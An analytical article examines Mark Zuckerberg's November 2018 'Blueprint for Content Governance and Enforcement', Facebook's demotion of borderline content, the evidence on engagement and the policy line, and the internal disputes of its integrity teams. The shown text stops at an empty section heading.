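# Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 "Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement" and the demotion of borderline content

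## What Zuckerberg proposed in November 2018

On 15 November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Facebook, a social network with more than two billion users, published a note of about 4,500 words titled "A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement". It described how Facebook wrote and enforced its rules on what people may post, and what it planned to change. The two planned changes that matter most for what followed were to show posts that came close to breaking the rules to fewer people, and to have an independent body hear appeals against Facebook's decisions. The complete text is in a file of e-mails released by the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020). A Facebook employee in Amsterdam had pasted it into a message of 3 June 2020 to a Dutch group working on disinformation, commenting that it was relatively old but gave a good idea of the wider context.

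### Feeds, rules and demotion

A Facebook user's home page is a feed, a column of posts from friends, groups the user has joined and pages the user follows. Meta (Facebook's parent company, renamed in 2021) says most people have more posts waiting than they could browse in one session. Posts far down the column mostly go unseen, so Facebook uses an automated process called feed ranking to order the posts separately for each user.

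Mosseri (2018), in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, described the ranking process seven months before the note. The system starts with an inventory of all the posts a user could see. It then collects signals about each post, such as who wrote it and how many people have liked it. It uses these signals to predict how the user would respond, such as how likely they are to comment on the post or share it with a friend, and calculates a score from the predictions. The posts with the highest scores appear at the top. Facebook (2021), in *How machine learning powers Facebook's News Feed ranking algorithm*, put the inventory at more than 1,000 posts per user per day on average. The four steps (inventory, signals, predictions and score) have stayed the same, but the details have changed. By June 2026, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a lightweight model first cut the inventory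 to about 500 posts.

Many of those predictions are about engagement, such as whether a user will click, like, comment on, share or watch a post. Types of posts that reliably provoke reactions therefore tend to reach a large audience without anyone at the company selecting them.

Facebook ranks only posts that its Community Standards allow. These are the company's rules on nudity, hate speech, bullying, graphic violence, terrorism and other matters. The legal scholar Kate Klonick calls them "semipublic rules" and compares them to a body of law. In April 2018 Facebook also published the much more specific guidelines its reviewers use to apply the rules. The guidelines on graphic violence cover 18 types of content to remove, including images of visible internal organs and of charred or burning people. The policy line is the boundary the Community Standards set between content that stays up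 and content that comes down.

Removing a post takes it off the platform for everyone. Demoting a post (Facebook also says "reducing" its distribution) leaves it up but lowers its ranking score, so it appears further down in people's feeds and fewer of them see it. Facebook was already demoting posts before 2018, and its *People, Publishers, the Community* (2019) dates its "remove, reduce, and inform" strategy to 2016. Borderline content is content that Facebook allows but that comes close to violating its policies. Examples in Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* include a photo of a person in a sexually suggestive pose, speech with profanity, and gory images.

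### The occasion

The blueprint was the second in a series of notes that Zuckerberg was writing about the company's biggest problems. The first, "Preparing for Elections", appeared on 13 September 2018 and was about 3,000 words long. Engadget's *Zuckerberg says intel-sharing key to halting election meddling* (2018) said it essentially repeated past statements and security updates.

The second came out a day after The New York Times published *Delay, Deny and Deflect* (Frenkel, Confessore and colleagues, 2018), an investigation into how Facebook's leaders handled the discovery of Russian activity on the platform. According to Reuters, the investigation contended that Zuckerberg and other executives had tried to deflect criticism over Russian propaganda, and revealed that Facebook had used a public relations firm to attack critics and rivals.

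Facebook had already scheduled a press call for the 15th to present the note and its second Community Standards enforcement report. The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg really wants you to know he reads the New York* (2018) reported that the call was planned for 45 minutes and lasted nearly two hours. Axios' *Zuckerberg responds to criticism after major New York Times story* (2018) reported that Zuckerberg spent much of it on the Times story and on the firm Definers Public Affairs. The transcript from Facebook (2018) confirms this. Of the 27 reporters who asked questions, four asked about the appeals body and none asked about borderline content. Zuckerberg returned to that subject unprompted, first when answering a question about bullying and later when he remarked that it had drawn few questions, although it was "one of the most important things" the company would be doing.

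Zuckerberg told the reporters that the company had been working on the November note for a couple of months, and the September note shows that the series was under way before the Times published, which suggests that the November note was not simply damage control. AlgorithmWatch's *Why Zuckerberg’s “Independent Governance and Oversight” board is not gonna fly*, an early critique from an advocacy group that studies automated decisions, left open whether the note was a sharp turn in the company's thinking or another of its red herrings.

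### Rules, reviewers and automated detection

The first of the note's nine parts covers the Community Standards and the people who write and enforce them. A policy team in more than ten offices across six countries wrote the rules. Around 30,000 people enforced them and reviewed more than two million pieces of content a day. The 30,000 included staff other than reviewers. On the press call, Zuckerberg counted engineers and security experts as part of the enforcement effort, and Monika Bickert, who led the policy team, said the reviewers were a mix of employees and contract workers.

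Zuckerberg acknowledged that for some types of content the review teams made the wrong call in more than 1 out of every 10 cases, mostly through errors in applying the rules rather than disagreement about what the rules should be. If that rate held across all two million daily reviews, there would be about 200,000 mistakes a day. The rate of 1 in 100 that he mentioned as a hypothetical improvement would still leave 20,000. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta announced that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% since it began trying to reduce over-enforcement, but this relative figure can't be converted into a rate like 1 in 10.

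The second part is about finding harmful content automatically. For most of its history, Facebook had waited for users to report a post before anyone reviewed it. By 2018 it was training AI systems to flag posts for reviewers and, in simple cases such as spam, to remove them outright. Zuckerberg measured progress by the proactive rate, the share of removed content that the company found before a user reported it. The rate was 99% for terrorist content and 96% for nudity, but only 52% for hate speech, where a system has to tell an attack from, say, a post that quotes a slur to condemn it. In Myanmar, where Zuckerberg admitted that the company had been too slow to act, the rate for hate speech rose from 13% in the last quarter of 2017 to about 63% in the third quarter of 2018. The rate for bullying was only about 15%, according to Reuters. Guy Rosen, the vice president in charge of safety products,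 doubted that it would ever catch up with the others, because a caption such as "you're crazy" can be affectionate or cruel, and often only the person in the photo knows which.

These percentages are easy to misread because the denominator is the content Facebook removed. Hate speech that nobody found isn't counted, so a company could reach 100% while missing most of the hate speech on its platform. AlgorithmWatch raised the opposite worry, that the figure doesn't show how many flagged posts were innocent. By 2021 Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech had passed 97%, but the company acknowledged in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

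In the third part, Zuckerberg claimed that wherever the company draws the policy line, posts get more engagement on average as they come closer to it. He promised to train AI systems to detect posts close to the line and to show those posts to fewer people.

### The promised control

In the fourth part, Zuckerberg proposed letting users decide how much borderline content they see. He reasoned that if a system could recognise such content well enough to demote it, the company could also give people control over it. The first control would be "on by default", according to the text in the Dutch Ministry of Health file, so everyone would see less borderline content unless they opted out. People could opt out because the content broke no rule. Later controls might let Facebook loosen its rules in areas such as nudity, where norms differ from country to country. Zuckerberg said the company would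 not consider allowing more until its AI could reliably remove the material for everyone who did not want it, and that no control would allow content that could cause real-world harm.

AlgorithmWatch liked the idea of giving users control but expected little from this version, because the company's uncertain definitions and error-prone classifiers would already have sorted the posts users were choosing among. Letting users opt out also conflicts somewhat with the purpose of demotion. Zuckerberg wanted demotion to discourage people from making borderline posts, but each user who opts out gives those posts back a little of their audience. Demotion can discourage such posts only if most users keep the default setting, which they probably would.

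The closest thing to the promised control appeared first on Instagram, which Facebook owned. Facebook's *Introducing Sensitive Content Control* (2021) announced a setting for Explore, the part of Instagram that shows posts from accounts a user does not follow. The setting covered posts that might upset people without necessarily breaking the rules, such as sexually suggestive or violent ones. The default was "Limit", but adults could choose "Allow" to see more of these posts, and anyone could choose "Limit Even More" to see fewer.

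Facebook added comparable settings to its own feed in 2023, nearly five years after the note. Accounts of what they allowed differ. According to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook changes news feed to allow users to manage spam*, users could choose to see more demoted content in any of four categories: low-quality, unoriginal, sensitive and fact-checked posts. Innovation & Tech Today reported that users could only keep violent or graphic content at the default level or reduce it. If that is right, Facebook let people opt out of demotion for spam and copied posts but not for the violent posts nearest the policy line, a narrower choice than the one Zuckerberg had described. Kantra (2024), in *Tired of Junk Facebook Posts?*, found the settings several menus deep in the mobile app and noted that many people did not know about them. As of March 2026, Meta's *User Control* still lists a sensitive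 content control for the posts the company recommends.

### Bias, appeals and oversight

From the fifth part on, Zuckerberg discussed what happens when the systems make mistakes. They may treat some groups of people unfairly, and he pointed out that two common ideas of fairness conflict here: equality of treatment, which means applying the same rule to everyone, and equality of impact, which means that the rule should affect different groups equally. A rule against some kind of language may catch one community's posts much more often than another's, and equalizing the results would mean treating the two communities differently. The company had started work that year on tools for checking its systems against a clear definition of fairness, but Zuckerberg did not say which definition it would use.

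The sixth part covers appeals within the company. Facebook began letting people appeal the removal of their own posts in 2018, and planned to let them also appeal decisions on posts they had reported. Appeals had corrected many errors, but Zuckerberg acknowledged that a post that is hard to judge the first time is often still hard to judge on appeal.

In the seventh part, Zuckerberg announced an independent body that would hear people's appeals of content decisions and issue transparent, binding rulings. It was planned for the end of 2019.

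### Prevalence, and regulation built on it

The last two parts, on transparency and on regulation, rest on one measure, prevalence, which is the share of all content views that fall on rule-breaking content. In the third quarter of 2018 it was between 0.23% and 0.27% for graphic violence, or roughly one view in 400. Facebook (2019) explained in *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* that it uses this measure because content does harm by being seen, and views are very unevenly spread. A single post with a million views adds a hundred times as much to prevalence as a thousand posts with ten views each, even though the thousand posts would count for more in a tally of removals.

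Rosen said on the press call that the company estimates prevalence by drawing a sample of the content that people viewed and having reviewers check each item against the Community Standards. The sample therefore includes violations that the detection systems missed or removed too late. The method needs very careful labelling, because wrongly marking one innocent view in a hundred as a violation would add about a percentage point to the estimate, four times the figure that Facebook published for graphic violence. An outside advisory group nonetheless judged prevalence, the proactive rate and the count of content acted on to be reasonable measures, according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019).

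Zuckerberg promised that by late 2019 the company would publish such figures every quarter and hold a conference call each time, as it does for its financial results. Quarterly reports followed, but in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) the company announced that it would switch to two a year from 2026, to match the timetable of European Union reporting rules.

In the ninth part, on regulation, Zuckerberg proposed that governments first require internet companies to report the prevalence of harmful content and then require them to reduce it. Once all the major services published this figure, society could agree on acceptable rates for each type of content. He compared harmful content to crime, which people expect a city's authorities to keep low but not to eliminate. Without agreed rates, he wrote, people judge a service by individual examples of bad content, which will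 always exist on a network of two billion users. Facebook was already working with the French government on an approach to regulation and hoped to do the same with the European Commission. Zuckerberg said he wanted to avoid rules that used other metrics, dictated technical methods, or were so burdensome that only established companies could comply.

AlgorithmWatch agreed that defining acceptable rates was worth exploring, but objected that a duty to report metrics would require nothing of Facebook that it did not already want to do. Zuckerberg's note also does not mention that prevalence depends on rules Facebook writes itself. If Facebook relaxes a rule, prevalence falls even if people see exactly the same posts. Borderline content by definition breaks no rule, so it does not count towards prevalence. A regulator that held Facebook to this number alone could not tell whether the company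 had kept its promise to demote such posts.

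## The natural engagement pattern and the case for demotion

Zuckerberg's case for demoting borderline content starts from the claim that "people naturally engage with more sensational content," which he made on the press call, according to Bloomberg News' *Facebook changes algorithm to reduce viral posts* (2018). In the note, he compared this pattern to cable news and tabloids and illustrated it with two graphs.

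The horizontal axis of both graphs runs from harmless posts on the left to prohibited posts on the right, with the policy line in between. The height of the curve shows engagement. In the first graph, the natural engagement pattern, the curve stays low across most of the allowed range and climbs steeply just before the policy line. In the second, it falls towards the line. Social Media Today, a trade publication, explained that controversial posts that broke no rule had been getting more distribution, and that Facebook wanted them to get less the closer they came to breaking one.

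Neither graph has numbers or data points; both are sketches of a hypothesis. *Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022), a study of demotion across several platforms, remarks that they "look mathematical, but are not". Zuckerberg attributed the pattern to Facebook's research, but he did not explain how the company measured a post's distance from the line, or whether it counted engagement per view or in total. The choice between per-view and total engagement matters because feed ranking shows engaging posts to more people, so a small difference in how people react to a post can grow into a large difference in total engagement.

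The argument built on them has five premises:

1. People engage more, on average, with posts that come closer to the policy line.
2. They do so wherever Facebook draws the line.
3. They do so even though they say afterwards that they dislike the posts.
4. If Facebook shows such posts to fewer people, authors will make fewer of them.
5. With less sensationalism, discussion becomes healthier and more people feel safe taking part.

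The "virtuous cycle" Zuckerberg predicted depends on all five. A more modest case for demotion requires only that people dislike these posts, because showing them fewer is then worthwhile even if no author changes what they post.

### Moving the line

Zuckerberg addressed the objection that Facebook could instead move the line and remove the posts just inside it. He agreed that this was sometimes worth considering, but argued that it would leave the incentive in place, because the pattern "seems to exist no matter where we draw the lines". Whether he was right depends on why people engage with posts near the line, which he did not explain.

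To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose every post has an intensity score from 1 to 10, Facebook removes everything above 8, and a post's engagement is initially ten times its score. The most engaging post allowed scores 8 and gets 80. Facebook then moves the line to 6. If people respond to intensity, the most engaging post allowed now gets 60. If they respond to nearness to the line, a post that scores 6 now gets 80, because it is as close to the line as the 8 used to be.

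| Intensity of post | Engagement with the line at 8 | Line at 6, if intensity attracts | Line at 6, if nearness attracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 8 | 80 | removed | removed |

With the line at 8, both explanations predict the same engagement for every post, so they cannot be distinguished using a graph for a single position of the line. Facebook would have to tighten a rule and compare engagement with the same kinds of posts before and after. Zuckerberg reported no such comparison. He mentioned that the pattern held for revealing photos and for offensive posts that fall short of hate speech, which suggests that it recurs under different rules but is not evidence that the peak moves with the line when a rule changes.

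If intensity attracts people, moving the line achieves much of what Zuckerberg wanted. Authors still gain by going right up to the line, but they gain a quarter less and their posts there are milder. The case for demoting posts rather than removing them would then need another reason, such as the value of leaving them up for people who want to see them. If nearness to the line attracts people, Facebook could keep tightening its rules without ever reducing the most that authors can gain.

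Few users seem likely to know where the line is, so they are probably not drawn to posts because they are close to it. The peak could still partly re-form for other reasons. People may judge a post against the rest of their feed, so a 6 would become more striking once the 8s had gone. Posts also compete for places in the feed, so the 6s would take the places of the 7s and 8s, and more people would see them. The actual result may well fall between the two columns of the table.

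Gillespie calls the idea that people engage more with content as it nears the limit of what is allowed, wherever that limit is set, "a very specific theory of culture and taste" and doubts that it is correct. He also points out that the theory is convenient for Facebook, because if the pattern is natural, the company is coping with human nature and can act responsibly without admitting blame.

### What counts as near the line

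It is easy to imagine nudity on a scale from fully clothed to naked, with a rule somewhere along it. Sahar Massachi, who co-founded the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on safety at social media companies, offers similar scales for other subjects in *Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose* (2022). One runs from a verbal argument through some violence to graphic violence, another from sadness to self-harm, and a third from exaggeration through misinformation to harmful misinformation.

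The misinformation scale is the least convincing, and it matters most because Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook was focusing mainly on clickbait and misinformation. A false story does not become more likely to break a rule as it becomes more sensational. A dull false claim about the dose of a medicine could do more harm than a wild one about aliens, and far fewer people would share it. Clickbait fits even less well, because a headline that withholds the key fact to make people click does not get closer to breaking a rule against, say, hate speech as it becomes more annoying.

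Gillespie (2022), in *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning*, makes the general objection that the term "borderline" treats complicated social behaviour as if it lay on a single line from acceptable to unacceptable. The list of demoted content that Facebook later published supports this objection. One group covers things users say they dislike, such as clickbait, another covers low-quality and inaccurate posts, including misinformation, and a third covers posts close to breaking the Community Standards. Only the third group fits Zuckerberg's graph. Facebook can still have good reasons to demote clickbait, but they come from what users say about it, not from how close it comes to breaking a rule.

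Because nobody can measure how close a post is to violating a policy, Massachi proposes using the share of posts that are harmful, which a company can measure. He redraws Zuckerberg's first graph with predicted engagement on the horizontal axis and the percentage of harmful posts on the vertical axis. A company could sort its posts into bands by predicted engagement, have reviewers check a sample from each band, and publish the results. If, hypothetically, 1% of posts in the lowest band and 5% in the highest were harmful, ranking by engagement would be moving harmful posts towards the top of people's feeds.

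This version needs no scale of intensity and would work as well for misinformation as for nudity. But it measures something somewhat different, because it counts only harmful posts, not those that come close to being harmful. A company could do the same for borderline posts if its reviewers could agree on which posts were borderline.

### Engagement, quality and dislike

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest public collection of evidence on whether people engage more with worse posts. It came from a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Many participants had found that posts with higher predicted or actual engagement tended to score worse on measures of quality such as toxicity and spam. They did not find this everywhere, but they described the relationship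 as large and as an important problem in ranking.

The first item in the accompanying list of public evidence is Zuckerberg's own sentence about the policy line, which is the claim the list is meant to support. The most relevant independent item is an internal Facebook analysis from 2019, which has nearly the form Massachi later proposed. It found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality under Facebook's own scoring system. A 2020 analysis found that users more often rated posts "bad for the world" when the posts had very high reach, especially in the top 1 or 2 percent. Outside researchers found that posts on Facebook and Twitter about political opponents were shared about twice as often as posts about the author's own side, and that each additional moral-emotional word made a tweet 12% more likely to be shared. These findings fit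 the idea that provocative posts do well, but none of the studies measured how close posts were to a policy line.

Cunningham and colleagues also warn against inferring the pattern from posts that a ranked feed has already selected. Suppose a feed scores each post from 1 to 10 for engagement and from 1 to 10 for quality, and shows only posts whose two scores add up to at least 12. A post that scores 3 for quality appears only if it scores 9 or 10 for engagement, while a post that scores 9 for quality needs only a 3 for engagement. Among the posts shown, the bad ones will look more engaging than the good ones even if the two scores are unrelated across all posts. Massachi's chart would have the same flaw unless the company drew it for all the posts waiting to be ranked.

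Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one doesn't solve this either. In a 2020 experiment, switching people to a chronological feed raised the share of views that went to untrustworthy content by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Twitter users saw marginally abusive tweets at a rate about 8% higher in chronological feeds than in ranked ones. But the ranked feeds in both studies used measures of quality as well as engagement, and those measures may have pushed the bad posts down, so the results don't show that ranking by engagement favours better posts.

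Some evidence from Twitter contradicts this pattern. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) used a language model to reword toxic political tweets politely while keeping their message. The average toxicity score fell from 0.71 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then trained statistical models to predict likes and retweets from a tweet's text and its author, and applied them to the reworded versions. The models predicted slightly more engagement for the polite tweets than the toxic originals had received. Across their data, tweets with higher toxicity scores also tended to get less engagement.

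If that result holds generally, rudeness alone does not explain the natural engagement pattern. But nobody posted the polite versions, and Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that Twitter's algorithms may have been limiting the reach of toxic tweets, which would make them look less engaging than they naturally are. They also counted only likes and retweets, whereas people angered by a tweet may be more likely to reply. Finally, Zuckerberg's claim was about sensational and provocative posts, which can include polite tweets about a scandal.

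The evidence that people dislike what they engage with comes mostly from surveys. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Milli and colleagues, who showed people tweets from their own engagement-ranked timelines and asked whether they wanted to see more of that type. The answers were 0.18 standard deviations lower for political tweets than for other tweets, a small but real gap between what the ranking selected and what people said they wanted. But most political tweets don't come close to breaking a platform's rules, so this comparison doesn't isolate borderline content.

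A 2022 Facebook test addressed Zuckerberg's point more directly. The company used signals such as people clicking the X on a post to predict what they would dislike, and ranked posts accordingly. The prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10%, and people rated more posts as worth their time. So people seem to dislike some of the posts that spread most widely.

How much users say they dislike borderline content depends on how the company asks. Workshop participants had often found that people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If a company tries different wordings until one supports the demotion it already has in mind, it learns little about what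 its users want.

### Do authors respond to lost reach?

Zuckerberg's incentive argument requires authors to notice that their borderline posts reach fewer people and to change what they write. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) came close to testing this on Facebook in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*. They studied 412 million public comments that adult users in the United States made between June and August 2022. An automated classifier scored each comment on how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, so that people saw them only if they switched to viewing all comments. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned the people who wrote them.

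A comment just above a threshold is almost the same as one just below it, but Facebook is much more likely to act on the one above. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of Facebook's action by comparing what the two groups of commenters did next, much as in a randomised experiment. They also had to allow for exceptions, such as low-scoring comments that Facebook took down after users reported them.

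Deleting people's comments reduced their later rule-breaking. Among people with no recent violations, those whose comments fell just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted over the following week. Deletion reduced that number by about 0.12, or roughly half. People whose comments were deleted also commented less at first, but that effect faded within a few weeks, while the drop in rule-breaking lasted for at least 28 days.

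Hiding had no detectable effect. In the week after Facebook hid a comment, hidden or deleted comments by the comment's author increased by an estimated 0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.011 to 0.026). This null result is fairly informative because even the most favourable end of the interval is only about a tenth of the effect of deletion, although the two estimates come from different thresholds and therefore from somewhat different authors.

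The obvious explanation is that Facebook told authors when it deleted their comments but not when it hid them. An author who never learns that a comment was hidden has no reason to write differently. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues caution that they could measure effects only at the thresholds Facebook was using, and that hiding might have a larger effect at a different threshold.

I would expect lost reach to matter more to people who post for a living than to someone arguing in a comment thread.

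Publishers track their metrics, and Cunningham and colleagues note that many report being sensitive to changes in ranking. Facebook found in 2019 that many of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users had administrators abroad, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia. Their main tactic was to repost material that had already drawn high engagement. People who choose posts this way would presumably drop a type of post that stopped drawing engagement. A page also loses much more from a lasting penalty on everything it publishes than a commenter loses from one hidden comment. The Facebook study is therefore evidence against Zuckerberg's premise for ordinary commenters, but it doesn't settle whether the premise holds for professionals, who produce much of the clickbait he was worried about.

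### Do readers join in?

The last step in Zuckerberg's argument was that people who see less sensationalism will feel safer and take part more. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, tested a similar idea in two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network where neighbours talk under their real names. Each trial had 100,000 users, half of whom had offensive content filtered out of what they saw.

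In the first trial, in 2022, Nextdoor hid a comment only after a member had reported it and a model had predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. By then many people had already read it, and views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, an automated tool called Perspective scored posts and comments for toxicity almost as soon as people wrote them, and Nextdoor hid those that scored 0.70 or more out of 1. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and views of offensive comments by about 70%.

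Grüning and Katsaros found no significant change in either trial in how often people visited, how much they read or how much they posted. People who were shown less of the offensive content did not write less of it either. The only measure of consumption that changed was the average toxicity of the comments people viewed in the second trial, which fell by 4.8% in the filtered group and by 2.6% in the control group. The filter worked by hiding toxic comments, so this result reflects the filter more than any change in what people chose to read.

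The 95% reduction in the second trial changed little of what people saw, because offensive posts accounted for only about one in every 1,750 post views in the control group. It was therefore unlikely to change how often people visited. The trials were large enough to detect very small effects, so the null results are solid for Nextdoor, but a filter might matter more on a network where people see abuse every day. Grüning and Katsaros also measured only behaviour, so they cannot tell whether people felt safer.

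The Facebook comment study hints that making discussion healthier may not increase it. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting a rule-breaking comment led the other participants to break the rules less, but they also posted about seven fewer comments. Some of those comments may have just continued a quarrel, so losing them would be an improvement, though not the wider participation that Zuckerberg predicted.

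The Nextdoor trials do not test whether authors respond to lost reach, because Nextdoor randomised viewers. An author's posts disappeared for readers in the filtered group and stayed visible to those in the control group, whichever group the author was in. People with the filter also still talked to neighbours without it. To test the whole cycle, Nextdoor would have to filter some entire neighbourhoods and not others, then see whether people in the filtered ones began to write differently.

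## How Facebook demoted borderline content, and where it stopped

### From classifier to feed

Facebook demotes a post, such as a photo of someone in a sexually suggestive pose, in four steps. A classifier, a program trained on examples that people have labelled, scores how likely the photo is to belong to a category that Facebook wants to show less. A score above a threshold triggers a penalty. The ranking system then reduces the photo's ranking score by a percentage, so a 50% demotion halves it. Finally, the system sorts the feed again, and the photo lands further down. According to Meta, the size of the penalty can depend on how often the person who posted the photo has broken the rules and on the classifier's confidence.

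An offensive post that falls short of hate speech goes through the same steps, but its classifier has a harder job. Suppose someone mocks the manners of people from a neighbouring country, and a hate speech classifier gives the post a score of 0.6. If six in ten posts with that score break the rule, the score is the probability that the post is hate speech, not a measure of how close it comes to hate speech. Facebook can then treat the post as likely violating, a term that Meta's *Content Likely Violating our Community Standards* uses for content that Meta's systems predict breaks a rule but that nobody has confirmed as a violation. Once a reviewer has checked the post, Facebook either removes it or accepts that it is allowed, so the doubt that justified the demotion is gone. A borderline post, however, is still borderline after a reviewer has confirmed that it breaks no rule.

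Facebook has also demoted posts that outside fact-checkers rated false, and posts it considered low-quality.

| Content | Why Facebook demotes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline | It is allowed but close to a rule | A sexually suggestive photo |
| Likely violating | A system predicts that it breaks a rule | A probable case of hate speech that nobody has reviewed |
| Fact-checked | A fact-checker has rated it false or misleading | A doctored video of a politician |
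| Low-quality | Users dislike it, or it rewards poor publishing | Clickbait |

Fact-checkers are slower than classifiers. TIME's *Facebook Employees Found a Simple Way To Tackle Misinformation* pointed out that a fact-check can take hours or days, by which time a post may already have gone viral. In May 2019 someone slowed a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, to 75% of its speed so that she seemed drunk. It drew more than 3 million views on a single page. Zuckerberg decided it broke no rule, so Facebook demoted it rather than removing it.

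### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a borderline post has a ranking score of 300 and an ordinary post has a score of 100. If Facebook halves the borderline post's score to 150, that post still ranks first. Facebook has to cut the score by more than two thirds to move the borderline post below the ordinary one. More generally, a post that scores *k* times as much as its competitor stays ahead unless Facebook cuts its score by a fraction greater than 1 − 1/*k*.

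| Borderline score as a multiple of the ordinary score | Penalty needed | Multiple left after a 90% penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | more than 67% | 0.3 |
| 10 | more than 90% | 1 |
| 100 | more than 99% | 10 |
| 300 | more than 99.7% | 30 |

Facebook's staff encountered the cases in the lower rows of this table. According to an internal report from October 2019, described in Bloomberg News' *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*, even a 90% demotion had little effect on posts that the ranking algorithms had, in some cases, amplified hundreds of times. Such a post could still be among the first things a user saw. The report's author worried that the feed was "becoming an arms race" between teams whose code had conflicting effects.

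Part of the gap came from a change Facebook made in January 2018, ten months before Zuckerberg's note, when it began ranking posts to encourage what it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the company measured these interactions with a points system. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected.

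Without the multipliers, a pleasant holiday photo with 100 likes would earn 100 points, while a provocative post with 40 likes and 20 significant comments would earn 640, even if all 20 commenters were complaining about it. Facebook would have to cut the provocative post's score by more than 84% to rank the photo first. If it stopped counting comments instead, the provocative post would earn 40 points, and no classifier would have to identify it as provocative.

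The integrity teams proposed several changes of this second kind, which don't depend on classifiers but also push down harmless posts that people enjoy discussing. Facebook's spokesman Joe Osborne said the company demoted posts that had been reshared many times only sparingly, because doing so affected benign speech along with misinformation.

### The integrity teams and the April 2020 briefing

Much of what outsiders know about these arguments comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager on one of the integrity teams, copied before she left in 2021. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, puts the collection at more than 1,300 documents. Many are proposals or complaints by individual employees, so they are better evidence of what staff thought than of what the company later did.

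Haugen's team, Civic Integrity, began in 2018 and grew out of a product team that built election-day reminders and other tools for voters. A former employee told Bloomberg News that Zuckerberg gave it no extra staff at first, so a small group had to police harmful political content on top of its election work. The documents show that integrity staff faced high barriers to launching anything new and had to explain any effect on growth and engagement. Staff who dealt with politicians could also object, and according to a document from December 2020, they commonly vetoed launches that would hurt "politically sensitive actors". Osborne replied that the team that sets the Community Standards also consults engineers and specialists in safety and human rights, but this didn't fully address the complaint, which was about ranking. Also in December 2020, soon after the US presidential election, Facebook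 disbanded Civic Integrity and moved it into a group later known as Central Integrity. Haugen told Congress that this felt like a betrayal of people who had sacrificed a great deal to keep the election safe.

Reshares were one of the main points of dispute. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. Staff later focused on "downstream MSI", a boost for posts predicted to draw comments and shares further along the chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health posts slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

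In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led the team, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. By her account, he was willing to test it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The change would probably have lowered MSI, which counted comments and shares, because it would have stopped rewarding posts for the comments and shares they would attract.

At what appears to be the same meeting, staff presented a plan against pages that built audiences by copying posts that had already gone viral. These pages accounted for 64% of the misinformation views on pages but only 19% of all page views, so a view on one of them was about seven and a half times as likely to be of misinformation as a view on any other page. The staff expected no loss of daily visits or likes, although some researchers thought MSI might fall. After hearing Zuckerberg's feedback, they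 "deprioritized" the plan in favour of projects with a clearer effect. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told TIME that researchers had pursued the idea, that initial results showed no significant impact, and that they had been free to continue. Zuckerberg did approve "personalized demotions", which lower a post only for users whose feedback suggests they don't want it. These later replaced the general demotion of borderline content.

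Facebook's engineering vice president, Lars Backstrom, told Hagey and Horwitz that any ranking system would promote some objectionable content and that the company had an integrity team for that reason. Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. But in August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said the downsides of relying on engagement for such sensitive subjects outweighed the benefits.

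The company also tried demoting all content on "sensitive" topics more harshly. According to The Washington Times (2023), views of news publishers fell, complaints about misinformation grew, and an internal analysis concluded that heavy demotions came at a "high and inefficient cost". By July 2022 Facebook had introduced the milder change worldwide. This counts in the company's favour, because it suggests that stronger demotion sometimes failed by the integrity teams' own standards as well as on engagement.

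### What demotion cost in engagement

Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook tested how its quality penalties affected activity by randomly assigning some users to a feed with fewer of these penalties. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (views of posts). After two years, they were less active than other users.

YouTube found a similar pattern when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group without the change.

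A company that judges demotions by short tests will therefore tend to reject some whose later gains would make up for the early losses. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms typically decide on launches using experiments that last one or two weeks, a period in which Facebook and YouTube would both have seen only the loss. Haugen described the same problem inside Facebook, where colleagues dropped ideas that could not produce results within three to six months.

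These results concern low-quality content more than borderline content. The penalties that mattered most in Facebook's experiment were those on clickbait and on "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. People may tire of clickbait but not of suggestive photos, so demoting the photos could permanently reduce engagement.

### When the demotions failed

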